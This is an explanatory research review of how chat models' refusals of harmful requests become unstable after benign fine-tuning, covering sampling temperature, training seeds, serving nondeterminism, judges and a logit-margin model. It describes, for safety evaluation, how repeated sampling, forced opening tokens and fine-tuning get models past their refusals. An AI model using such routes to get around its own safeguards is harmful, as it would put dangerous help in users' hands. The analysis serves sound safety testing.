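# Measuring how unstable refusals become after narrow fine-tuning

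## What a refusal is, what fine-tuning changes, and where variation can enter

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one job. Companies fine-tune chat models to sort documents, fill in forms or write in the house style. Most chat models have already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can disrupt this behavior even when the new examples have nothing to do with harm. The effect is often inconsistent, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

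Suppose a firm fine-tunes a chat model on a few thousand support tickets. On Monday a tester asks the model how to get into a stranger's email account, and it declines. On Tuesday the tester sends the same words and gets instructions. These two answers don't show whether fine-tuning broke the model's safety or Tuesday's answer was a glitch. Working out what they do show requires knowing how a refusal comes about.

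### How developers train refusal into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. That goal doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal afterwards, mostly by two methods. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The result is a tendency to refuse that is spread through the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Some companies also put a separate filter around the model, but the model's own refusal is text it generates token by token, like any other answer.

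A refusal is an answer that declines to give the help sought in a harmful request. The compliance rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that give that help. Some answers do neither, and instead lecture, offer a safe alternative or become incoherent. The refusal and compliance rates therefore may not add up to 100%, and refusals can fall without compliance rising.

### Supervised fine-tuning and adapters

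Supervised fine-tuning takes a list of examples, each with a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*, and changes the weights to make the target answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

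The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the customer's examples. If they are all support tickets, no term in the loss directly preserves refusals, so any change in refusals is a side effect.

Many firms freeze a model's original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns two thin matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. At rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 new weights for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million. The model computes with the sum, so an adapter can change its refusals even though the original weights stay frozen.

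In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began its reply with a plan for the robbery. When it was trained the same way on GSM8K instead, a set of school maths problems, it still refused.

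A fine-tuning run carries out such a recipe once and produces one set of weights. A number called the training seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. The same recipe with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

### From weights to an answer

At every step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token it could write next. Software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

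Suppose the model can choose between only two opening tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. This difference is called the margin. At temperature 1, the odds of refusal are e² to 1, so the helpful opening comes up about 12% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the effective margin doubles and the helpful opening comes up less than 2% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. If fine-tuning shrinks the margin from 2 to 1, the helpful opening rises from 12% to 27% at temperature 1, but greedy decoding still picks the refusal, so a firm that tests only with greedy decoding would miss the change.

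The serving stack sits between the weights and the user. It includes the engine that schedules requests, the kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic), the number format, the batching of several users' requests, and the hardware. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but on most hosted models it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. A computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Because the kernels lack batch invariance, the order of additions inside a model can depend on how many requests the server is handling, so other people's traffic can change an answer. The differences are usually tiny and matter only when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but once one token changes, the rest of the answer may differ too.

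### The 2023 finding and what followed

The worry about harmless training data goes back to Qi and colleagues in 2023. They gave models 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted the share that got a 5. One pass over the harmless Alpaca dataset raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. This was substantial damage, but much less than that from ten openly harmful examples, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8% over five passes. They ran everything at temperature 0 to reduce randomness, which is sensible for showing that the effect exists but doesn't measure how much answers vary from one draw to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines this variation by sampling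 repeatedly from models fine-tuned on general instruction data. One of these models scolded the user for asking it to insult Asian students on one try and wrote the insults on another.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a firm with support tickets, because Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions of every kind, unlike a set of tickets. Cao and colleagues found that such general data weakened refusal in most of their runs, while task-style data (the maths problems and a set of medical exam questions) mostly left it within a few points of the original. The exception was the maths set in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of safety after ordinary LoRA training on the same maths problems, and one of its two models was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A narrow task therefore lowers the risk in some set-ups but does not remove it, so a firm that trains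 only on tickets still needs to test its model.

Who does the fine-tuning is also changing. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft, by contrast, promised current customers continued training for two older models (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A firm starting today will probably look harder at open-weight models, and it may well then have to choose the serving stack and number format itself.

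### The quantity to measure

What the tester wants to know is a probability: how likely a given model, under given serving conditions, is to comply with a given request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write it for a request *c* as

Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1]

where *x* is an answer drawn from the model and *h* is the judge, the model or person that labels the answer as harmful or not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same thing an elicitation probability.

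Each response is a random draw with some probability of being a refusal. Two responses disagree 18% of the time if that probability is 10%, and half the time if it is 50%. Assuming nothing else changed overnight, the different responses on Monday and Tuesday rule out probabilities of 0% and 100%, but little in between.

Even a small chance of a harmful answer matters at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one such answer a day on average. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no customer fine-tuning, on 313 harmful requests. Its greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

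The probability belongs to one model, one wording and one set of conditions, and the measured value also depends on the judge. That gives six places where variation can enter:

- The training run. A new seed gives new weights, and in Cao and colleagues' experiments the compliance rates of three seeds of the same recipe lay up to 26 points apart.
- Sampling. The weights stay the same and the random draw of tokens differs.
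- Wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, with no intent to trick the model, could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.
- Serving. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's answers.
- Compression. Before release a firm may make a quantized build, a copy that stores the weights with fewer bits, and this rounds the numbers that the firm tested.
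- The judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a keyword rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. With 100 answers to each of 50 requests, every request had at least one "success", and some of the answers that passed were incoherent.

If the firm served the same weights on both days and the tester pasted the same words, sampling, serving and the judge are the only possible explanations for the difference. Compression could also explain it if an engineer swapped in a compressed copy of the model on Monday night.

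### Two models with the same compliance rate

Suppose a firm tests two candidate models on 100 harmful requests. Model A always complies with the same 10 requests and always refuses the other 90. Model B complies with each request one time in ten. Both have a compliance rate of 10%, so someone who reads only that number in a report cannot tell the models apart.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
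| Compliance rate | 10% | 10% |
| Requests whose label differs between two runs | 0 | 18 on average |
| Requests answered at least once in ten tries | 10 | about 65 |
| Variance between requests | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between answers to one request | 0 | 0.09 |

The last two rows use a decomposition that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies to model tests in general. Total variance equals the variance between questions plus the average variance between answers to the same question. The total is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) for both models, but the split between these two components differs.

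The difference between models A and B determines how the firm should test them. Repeating a request to model A wastes money because the answer is always the same, so the firm needs new requests to learn how A behaves beyond these 100. For model B, a repeat is as informative as a new request, and without repeats the firm couldn't distinguish B from A.

The two models also need different repairs. With model A, the firm can read the ten requests, look for what they share, and add refusal examples or a filter for that topic. Model B has no single topic to fix, but a lower temperature, a check on every answer before it goes out, or further training to strengthen refusal in general might help. A user who submits any request to model B ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, whereas resubmitting a request to model A gains nothing.

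Real models fall somewhere between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four chat models, without customer fine-tuning, under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests kept the same label across all 20 combinations, as with A, and the rest changed label at least once. Temperature can also shift where a single model falls. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 malicious prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out a great deal, so the average alone would understate the effect of temperature.

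### Flips and rate shifts

A flip is a change in the refusal label of one request between two runs, models or serving conditions. A rate shift is a change in the overall compliance rate. Suppose every answer is either a refusal or compliance, and compare two conditions on N requests. If *b* requests go from refusal to compliance and *c* go the other way, the flip rate is (b + c)/N and the rate shift is (b − c)/N. The rate shift can never be larger than the flip rate, but many requests can flip without changing the compliance rate. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model answer seven of 100 requests it used to refuse and refuse seven it used to answer, 14 requests have flipped and the rate shift is zero. The seven newly answered requests may be more harmful than the seven newly refused ones, and comparing only the compliance rates before and after fine-tuning would miss this.

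*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports nearly this pattern in repeated greedy runs on a fixed set of requests, with unchanged weights. Only 12% to 58% of answers were identical character for character, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the labels flipped, though the flips almost cancelled out. So a firm that fine-tunes a model and then sees 3% of labels flip has not yet shown that fine-tuning caused the flips.

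A flip rate also depends on the number of conditions compared, because it counts every request whose label changes at least once. Two runs of model B give a flip rate of 18%, five give about 41%, and twenty give about 88%, even though the model is unchanged. Flip rates from two tests are comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

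## Asking one model the same thing many times

The simplest way to look for unstable refusals is to send a model the same harmful request repeatedly, without changing its weights, and see whether the label on its response changes. Fraser and colleagues are an exception, but most researchers who have tried this used chat models as the developers released them. Their results give a baseline for how much a model's refusals vary before a firm fine-tunes it.

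### Larsen's 20 answers per request

The most detailed baseline comes from Larsen (revised October 2026), which tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. It answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer (some information, with caveats) or compliance.

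Larsen scores each request with a Safety Stability Index (SSI):

SSI = (count of the most common label) / (number of answers)

One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Twenty identical labels give an index of 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers share a label. The index doesn't depend on which label is most common, so a model that complies with a request every time also scores 1. The index therefore means little without the compliance rate.

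Gemma's label changed at least once on 18.4% of requests, Qwen 2.5's on 26.3%, Llama's on 27.3% and Qwen 3's on 27.7%. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the model, fell below the 0.8 threshold, so on most of the requests that flipped, only a few of the 20 answers differed from the rest. Each model was less stable on the requests it complied with more often.

Those 20 answers mix changes of temperature with changes of seed. Larsen therefore also counted flips among the five answers at each temperature, where only the sampling seed differs:

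| Requests that flipped across five seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Llama's flip rate more than quadruples between temperature 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's barely changes at temperatures above 0.3. The flips at temperature 0, in the first row, are surprising because greedy decoding involves no random draw. Numerical differences in serving explain some of them, as Qwen 2.5's five greedy answers were identical character for character on only 17.6% of requests. The judge also caused some by giving different labels to the same text, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips.

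Instability was concentrated in copyright requests, which made up 112 of the 876. Their mean index was 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. By comparison, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful at all. That seems plausible. The concentration also means that the headline flip rate depends a lot on how many copyright requests a test set contains. The category figures need some caution because the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups, which Larsen sorted by keyword, add up to about 132 unstable requests, while no single model had more than about 125 in total. The groups may overlap or pool several models.

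### What the sample-size advice covers

Larsen estimated how many answers per request a tester needs, using Llama's answers and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The procedure draws a few of a request's 20 answers at random and checks whether their majority label matches the majority label of all 20. One answer matched 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten matched 97.8%. With the temperature fixed and five seeds as the reference, a single greedy answer matched 98.7% of the time and a single answer at temperature 1.0 matched 90.3%. Larsen therefore recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test pools several temperatures.

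These agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the small sample is drawn from the same answers that set the reference. Three of the five seeds make up most of the reference, and all five match it by construction. Larsen finds that at temperature 1.0, agreement passes 97% only with all five seeds, but this doesn't show that five seeds would match a new, larger sample.

The bigger problem is that the majority label hides occasional compliance. Model B from the earlier comparison complies with each request one time in ten. Its majority label is almost always a refusal, most requests count as stable, and ten samples per request would lead a tester to conclude that the model refuses everything. The advice helps a tester find out what a model usually does, but a firm also wants to know how often it does the opposite, and agreement with the majority label puts no limit on that. Even if a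 model complies with a request 14% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 20 samples will all be refusals.

Larsen's estimate of an attacker's effort has the same limitation. Among the 454 pairs of request and model with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of tries to get one was two. But a pair that complies once in a thousand tries would almost never be included.

Angell and colleagues sampled much more heavily, with 10,000 answers per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, the second-largest increase in percentage points among five models. Between greedy decoding and 10,000 samples, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 until about 1,000 samples per request,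 and to more after that, so a firm that compares base models using only a handful of samples may pick the less safe one.

With that many samples per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would get at least one "harmful" answer even if the model refused every time. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate was lower, at most about one in 50,000 on Olmo's answers. If the judge was about as accurate on Llama's refusals, its errors explain only a small part of Llama's 74.0%.

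Because flip rates grow with the number of answers, Larsen's figures for one temperature (five answers) and for all temperatures together (twenty) are on different scales. A request with compliance probability *p* shows at least one flip in *n* answers with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At *p* = 1% that comes to 5% for five answers, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred.

Partial answers also inflate the rate. When Larsen counted them as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The 13.5-point drop comes from requests that got a mix of refusals and partial answers, but no compliant answers, in twenty tries. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance instead, the rate was 17.8%. The figure a firm should use depends on what its model reveals in partial answers, which the label doesn't record.

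In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues more broadly for sampling each prompt many times. Four models looked alike with three greedy answers to each of about 225 prompts, but differed with 20 to 100 answers per prompt. Temperature may explain part of this, because the larger test also ran at 0.5 and 0.8, while the smaller one ran only at 0. In principle, three answers per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of a model's average failure rate, but they give very little information about any single prompt.

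### The margin model

The margin explains why some requests flip and others don't. Suppose the model chooses once, at the start of its answer, between refusing (logit *r*) and complying (logit *c*), so that *m* = *r* − *c*. Sampling at temperature *T* weights each option by the exponential of its logit divided by *T*, so

P(comply) = exp(c/T) / (exp(r/T) + exp(c/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(m/T))

Only the margin matters, and temperature acts by rescaling it.

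| Margin *m* | Complies at T = 0.3 | Complies at T = 0.7 | Complies at T = 1.0 | Flips in five answers at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | almost never | 0.02% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5% | 12% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 33% | 38% | 90% |

Greedy decoding refuses in all three rows, although the request with a margin of 0.5 is nearly a coin toss at temperature 1.

For large margins the formula is close to exp(−m/T), so each logit of lost margin multiplies the chance of compliance by about 2.7 at temperature 1 and about 4.2 at temperature 0.7. By this formula, a request that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 at temperature 1 has a margin of about 9.2. If fine-tuning lowers the margin to 6, harmful answers become 25 times as common, but a majority label from 20 answers will almost certainly not show the change.

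The formula fits Larsen's table fairly well. It predicts that flip rates rise with temperature, and for three of the four models they do at every step. Qwen 3's plateau could also fit the formula if its requests are either very close to a tie, where they flip at any temperature above 0, or far from a tie.

Average compliance can move either way as temperature rises, because higher temperature pushes every probability toward 50%, up for requests the model tends to refuse and down for requests it tends to answer. Experiments disagree on the direction. In a calibration run with 100 answers per prompt, Broadwater found that failures rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In Larsen's data, compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Chouldechova and colleagues found it mostly flat. Under the formula, compliance should tend to rise when most margins are positive,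 as one would expect in models that refuse about 80% or more of the time, so Larsen's result counts somewhat against the formula. Larsen's explanation is that sampling at high temperature produces some incoherent text, which is neither refusal nor help, and the formula allows only those two outcomes.

### Is a refusal really one choice at the first token?

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined models' repeated answers to the same questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. In Qwen 3 8B, the same pattern held for two tokens taken together, "I" and "As" (as in "As a language model").

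Experiments that fix an answer's opening words support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had collapsed after fine-tuning and made every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version that had originally received about 10,000 refusal-training examples. They fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version that had received only 256, so about a third of its answers opened with an apology but were still unsafe.

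Scores built on one opening phrase can also be poor predictors of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" to measure Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to refuse. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labeled answers. Yet when a refused request was paired with an answered one, the score was higher for the refused request only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

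Compliant answers don't all open the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, "The" began 31% of the answers that didn't refuse and "To" another 28%. Suppose the refusal token leads each of ten compliant openings by 4 logits. Comparing it with any one of them suggests a 1.8% chance of compliance at temperature 1, but the ten together have a chance of about 15%. A margin measured against a single opening therefore overstates how stable the refusal is, so anyone measuring margins should first add up the probabilities of all the compliant openings.

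### Greedy decoding and small disturbances

With greedy decoding the formula gives no flips at all. Real systems do flip, as the first row of Larsen's table shows, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* traces its own greedy flips to the way the server batched requests. To include this, add a small random disturbance to the margin. If the disturbance follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *s*, a request with margin *m* changes sides when the disturbance falls below −*m*, and this happens with probability

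P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A margin equal to *s* flips 16% of the time, a margin of twice *s* 2.3%, and a margin of three times *s* about 0.1%. If rounding disturbs the margin by, say, 0.1 logits, then a request with a margin of 0.5 is practically safe under greedy decoding, although the same request complies 38% of the time at temperature 1.

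No one seems to have tested this curve on refusals. The closest test uses models that score other models' answers. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed reward models to 4 bits per weight and checked which of their decisions changed. A reward model gives each answer a number, and the margin is the difference between the numbers for two competing answers. They also tested three chat models as judges, where the margin is the difference between the logits for "A" and "B". The judges are more comparable to a model refusing a request, because their decisions also depend on the logits of the next token. The researchers measured the size of the disturbance, *s*, by comparing margins before and after compression, so they did not tune the curve to fit the changed decisions.

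| Model and 4-bit method | Flips predicted | Flips observed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Reward model, Qwen3-8B, NF4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, Mistral-7B, INT4-RTN | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-3B, INT4-RTN | 23.6% | 37.6% |

For reward models, the curve predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and compression method. For the judges, it predicted too many in four of six settings and too few in the other two, with far too few for Qwen2.5-3B. The judges in those two settings changed their verdicts at margins three to five times the size of the disturbance, where a bell curve predicts almost no flips. The curve also assumes that disturbances average out to zero, which isn't always true. For example, rounding to the nearest 4-bit value (INT4-RTN)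 shrank the smallest reward model's margins to roughly 60% of their original size.

The bell curve ranked decisions well by how likely they were to flip. On the reward models' benchmark, a flipped decision had a smaller margin than an unchanged one about 93% of the time. Any formula that falls as the margin grows gives the same ranking, so this result doesn't favor the bell curve in particular. When Shewale and colleagues predicted the overall flip rate on held-out problems, counting the flips on 200 problems from the same benchmark gave an average error of about 1 point, compared with 2.35 for the curve. The curve did better than counting when they applied a prediction to a different dataset. If refusals behave similarly, a firm can use margins to find the requests most likely to flip, but it should count flips directly to learn how many there are.

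### What shrinking margins would do

If fine-tuning on support tickets lowers a request's margin from 6 to 2, the greedy answer is still a refusal, but at temperature 1 the chance of seeing a flip in five answers rises from 1% to 47%. Fine-tuning that shrinks margins without reversing them should therefore produce a model that sometimes flips in use even though it passes a greedy test.

If training pushes the margin to −6, the model complies 99.75% of the time and flips become rare again. Flip rates are highest near a margin of zero, so a model that has lost its refusals can have the same flip rate as one with intact refusals. A firm that tracks only the flip rate during training could see it rise, then fall, and wrongly conclude that the refusals had recovered.

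There is little direct evidence for this. The closest comes from Guo and colleagues, who measured refusal margins before and after retraining all the weights of a chat model on 100 benign Alpaca examples. The margin is the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens, at the first position of the answer. Averaged over harmful requests, the output margin was positive before fine-tuning and no longer positive afterwards, so the average reversed instead of just shrinking. They don't report the spread across requests or any flip rates, so their result doesn't show how many requests ended up with margins near zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the same 100 examples with LoRA led to 11.0% unsafe answers, against 59.6% with full fine-tuning. Margins that shrank but stayed positive seem more likely with LoRA, but they report no margins for it.

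Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, tracked a similar quantity during training, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". Training Llama 3.1 8B on a single harmful example lowered this difference sharply, while training on a single benign example left it relatively stable. This is mildly reassuring for a firm with clean data, although the firm would be training on a few thousand tickets rather than one example.

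Two other papers measured related cases. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. By the margin formula, those models should mostly have passed through the unstable range into fairly steady compliance. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared the likelihood of a refusal with that of a helpful answer for each request, before and after fine-tuning. That is the right kind of measurement, but it used harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

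Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state just before it answers, to separate harmful from harmless requests. Where benign fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups' average scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size. The scores also spread out by a factor of 1.3, because some harmful requests' scores moved much further than others. This is indirect evidence, but it is roughly what we would expect if margins shrank unevenly. Uneven shrinking would explain why models start to flip between refusing and complying on some requests but still consistently refuse others.

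The fine-tuned models that kept their refusals may matter more to a firm with a narrow task, since most of them had trained on maths problems or medical exam questions. Their greedy compliance had hardly changed, but the gap in probe scores had fallen to 0.74 of its original size. If logit margins shrank too, these models would switch between refusing and complying more often under sampling than the originals, and Cao and colleagues' greedy test could not have detected this. This assumption is very uncertain, because probe scores don't measure logit margins, and a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also weakened at that position in every fine-tuned model.

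No published experiment appears to have settled this question by measuring each request's margin before and after narrow fine-tuning and then sampling the same requests repeatedly. The experiment would take little compute for a firm with access to the weights, since measuring the first-token margin requires only one pass through the model per request.

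## Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different seed

Sampling one model many times shows how that model behaves, but not how a model trained with the same recipe and a different seed would behave. A firm can test the weights it is about to release, so differences between seeds matter mostly when it relies on one fine-tuning run to predict another, such as when it retrains every month on new tickets or borrows a recipe that worked for someone else.

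### Five seeds on general instruction data

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two similar general datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca down to match Dolly's 14,624 examples. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds, for five passes over the data, and saved the model after every pass. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added another 50.

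Each checkpoint then answered the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, from death threats to unqualified medical advice. A Mistral model trained for the purpose judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The benchmark's harmfulness score is a compliance rate, the share of answers that gave such help.

They first tested the same models five times each at temperature 0.7, without retraining them. The five scores generally varied more for a fine-tuned model than for the original. The margin formula predicts this if fine-tuning moves more requests toward a tie, because those requests contribute most of the random variation in a single test.

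The widest gap between seeds was for Llama after four passes over Dolly, where one seed gave a compliance rate of 73% and another 82%. These models answered at temperature 0.7, so some of the nine-point gap is sampling luck. With an average compliance rate of 78%, sampling luck would be largest if every request had the same chance of a compliant answer. The score from 440 requests would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five tests would typically span 4.6 points. Real requests vary less, because many of them get the same label almost every time, so the seed probably accounts for most of the gap. But this was the most extreme of 20 comparisons (four combinations, five checkpoints each), so a typical gap between seeds was smaller.

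Fine-tuning raised compliance well above the original model's in all four combinations, and further passes either raised it more or left it at the new level. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models complied more often at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the results at the two temperatures overlapped so much across seeds that a researcher with only one seed could have concluded the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature.

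For the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, and then trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds. They changed only the answers and kept the same questions, adapter and training settings. Compliance was much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one pass than before training, and only slightly less safe by the end. They conclude that most of the damage comes from new content or a new format in the answers, and little from the mechanics of training.

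The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If Fraser and colleagues used those, part of the rise in compliance may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. That would also explain why training on the model's own answers changed so little. The differences between seeds would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence about chat models trained to refuse.

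The score also doesn't measure how harmful a compliant answer is. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama produced a harmless sentence about the economy and a fine-tuned Mistral produced a list of slurs, but the judge counted both as compliance.

### Three seeds on five kinds of data

Cao and colleagues used eight chat models, most of which refused nearly all harmful requests before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets, using three seeds for each combination, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They produced another 18 by fine-tuning all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets. Every run used 1,600 examples. Each model then gave one greedy answer to each of 288 harmful requests. Two judge models agreed on whether the answer complied for 98.7% of the LoRA answers.

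Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming tasks) consist of instructions with answers. GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each cover one kind of task. The table gives compliance rates in percent, from the lowest of the three LoRA seeds to the highest.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
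| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
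| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 11.1–17.4 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if compliance rose by at least 10 points. Excluding the last model in the table, which uses only part of its weights for each token, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Retraining all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did, producing compliance rates between 41% and 84%.

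In the first-seed LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, most of the rise in compliance came early. The median rise was 9 points after 200 training examples and 18 points after 400, compared with 22 points by the end. A firm therefore can't assume that a short training run is safe.

Under LoRA, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points across the three seeds of the same model and dataset. The largest LoRA gap, 26 points, was in Qwen3 14B after Code-Alpaca, where two seeds complied with 10.1% and 13.2% of requests and the third with 35.8%. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on Dolly produced an even larger gap, from 53.5% to 84.4%. The answers were decoded greedily, so random sampling did not cause these gaps. Rounding during serving can flip a few labels, but probably far too few to explain gaps this large.

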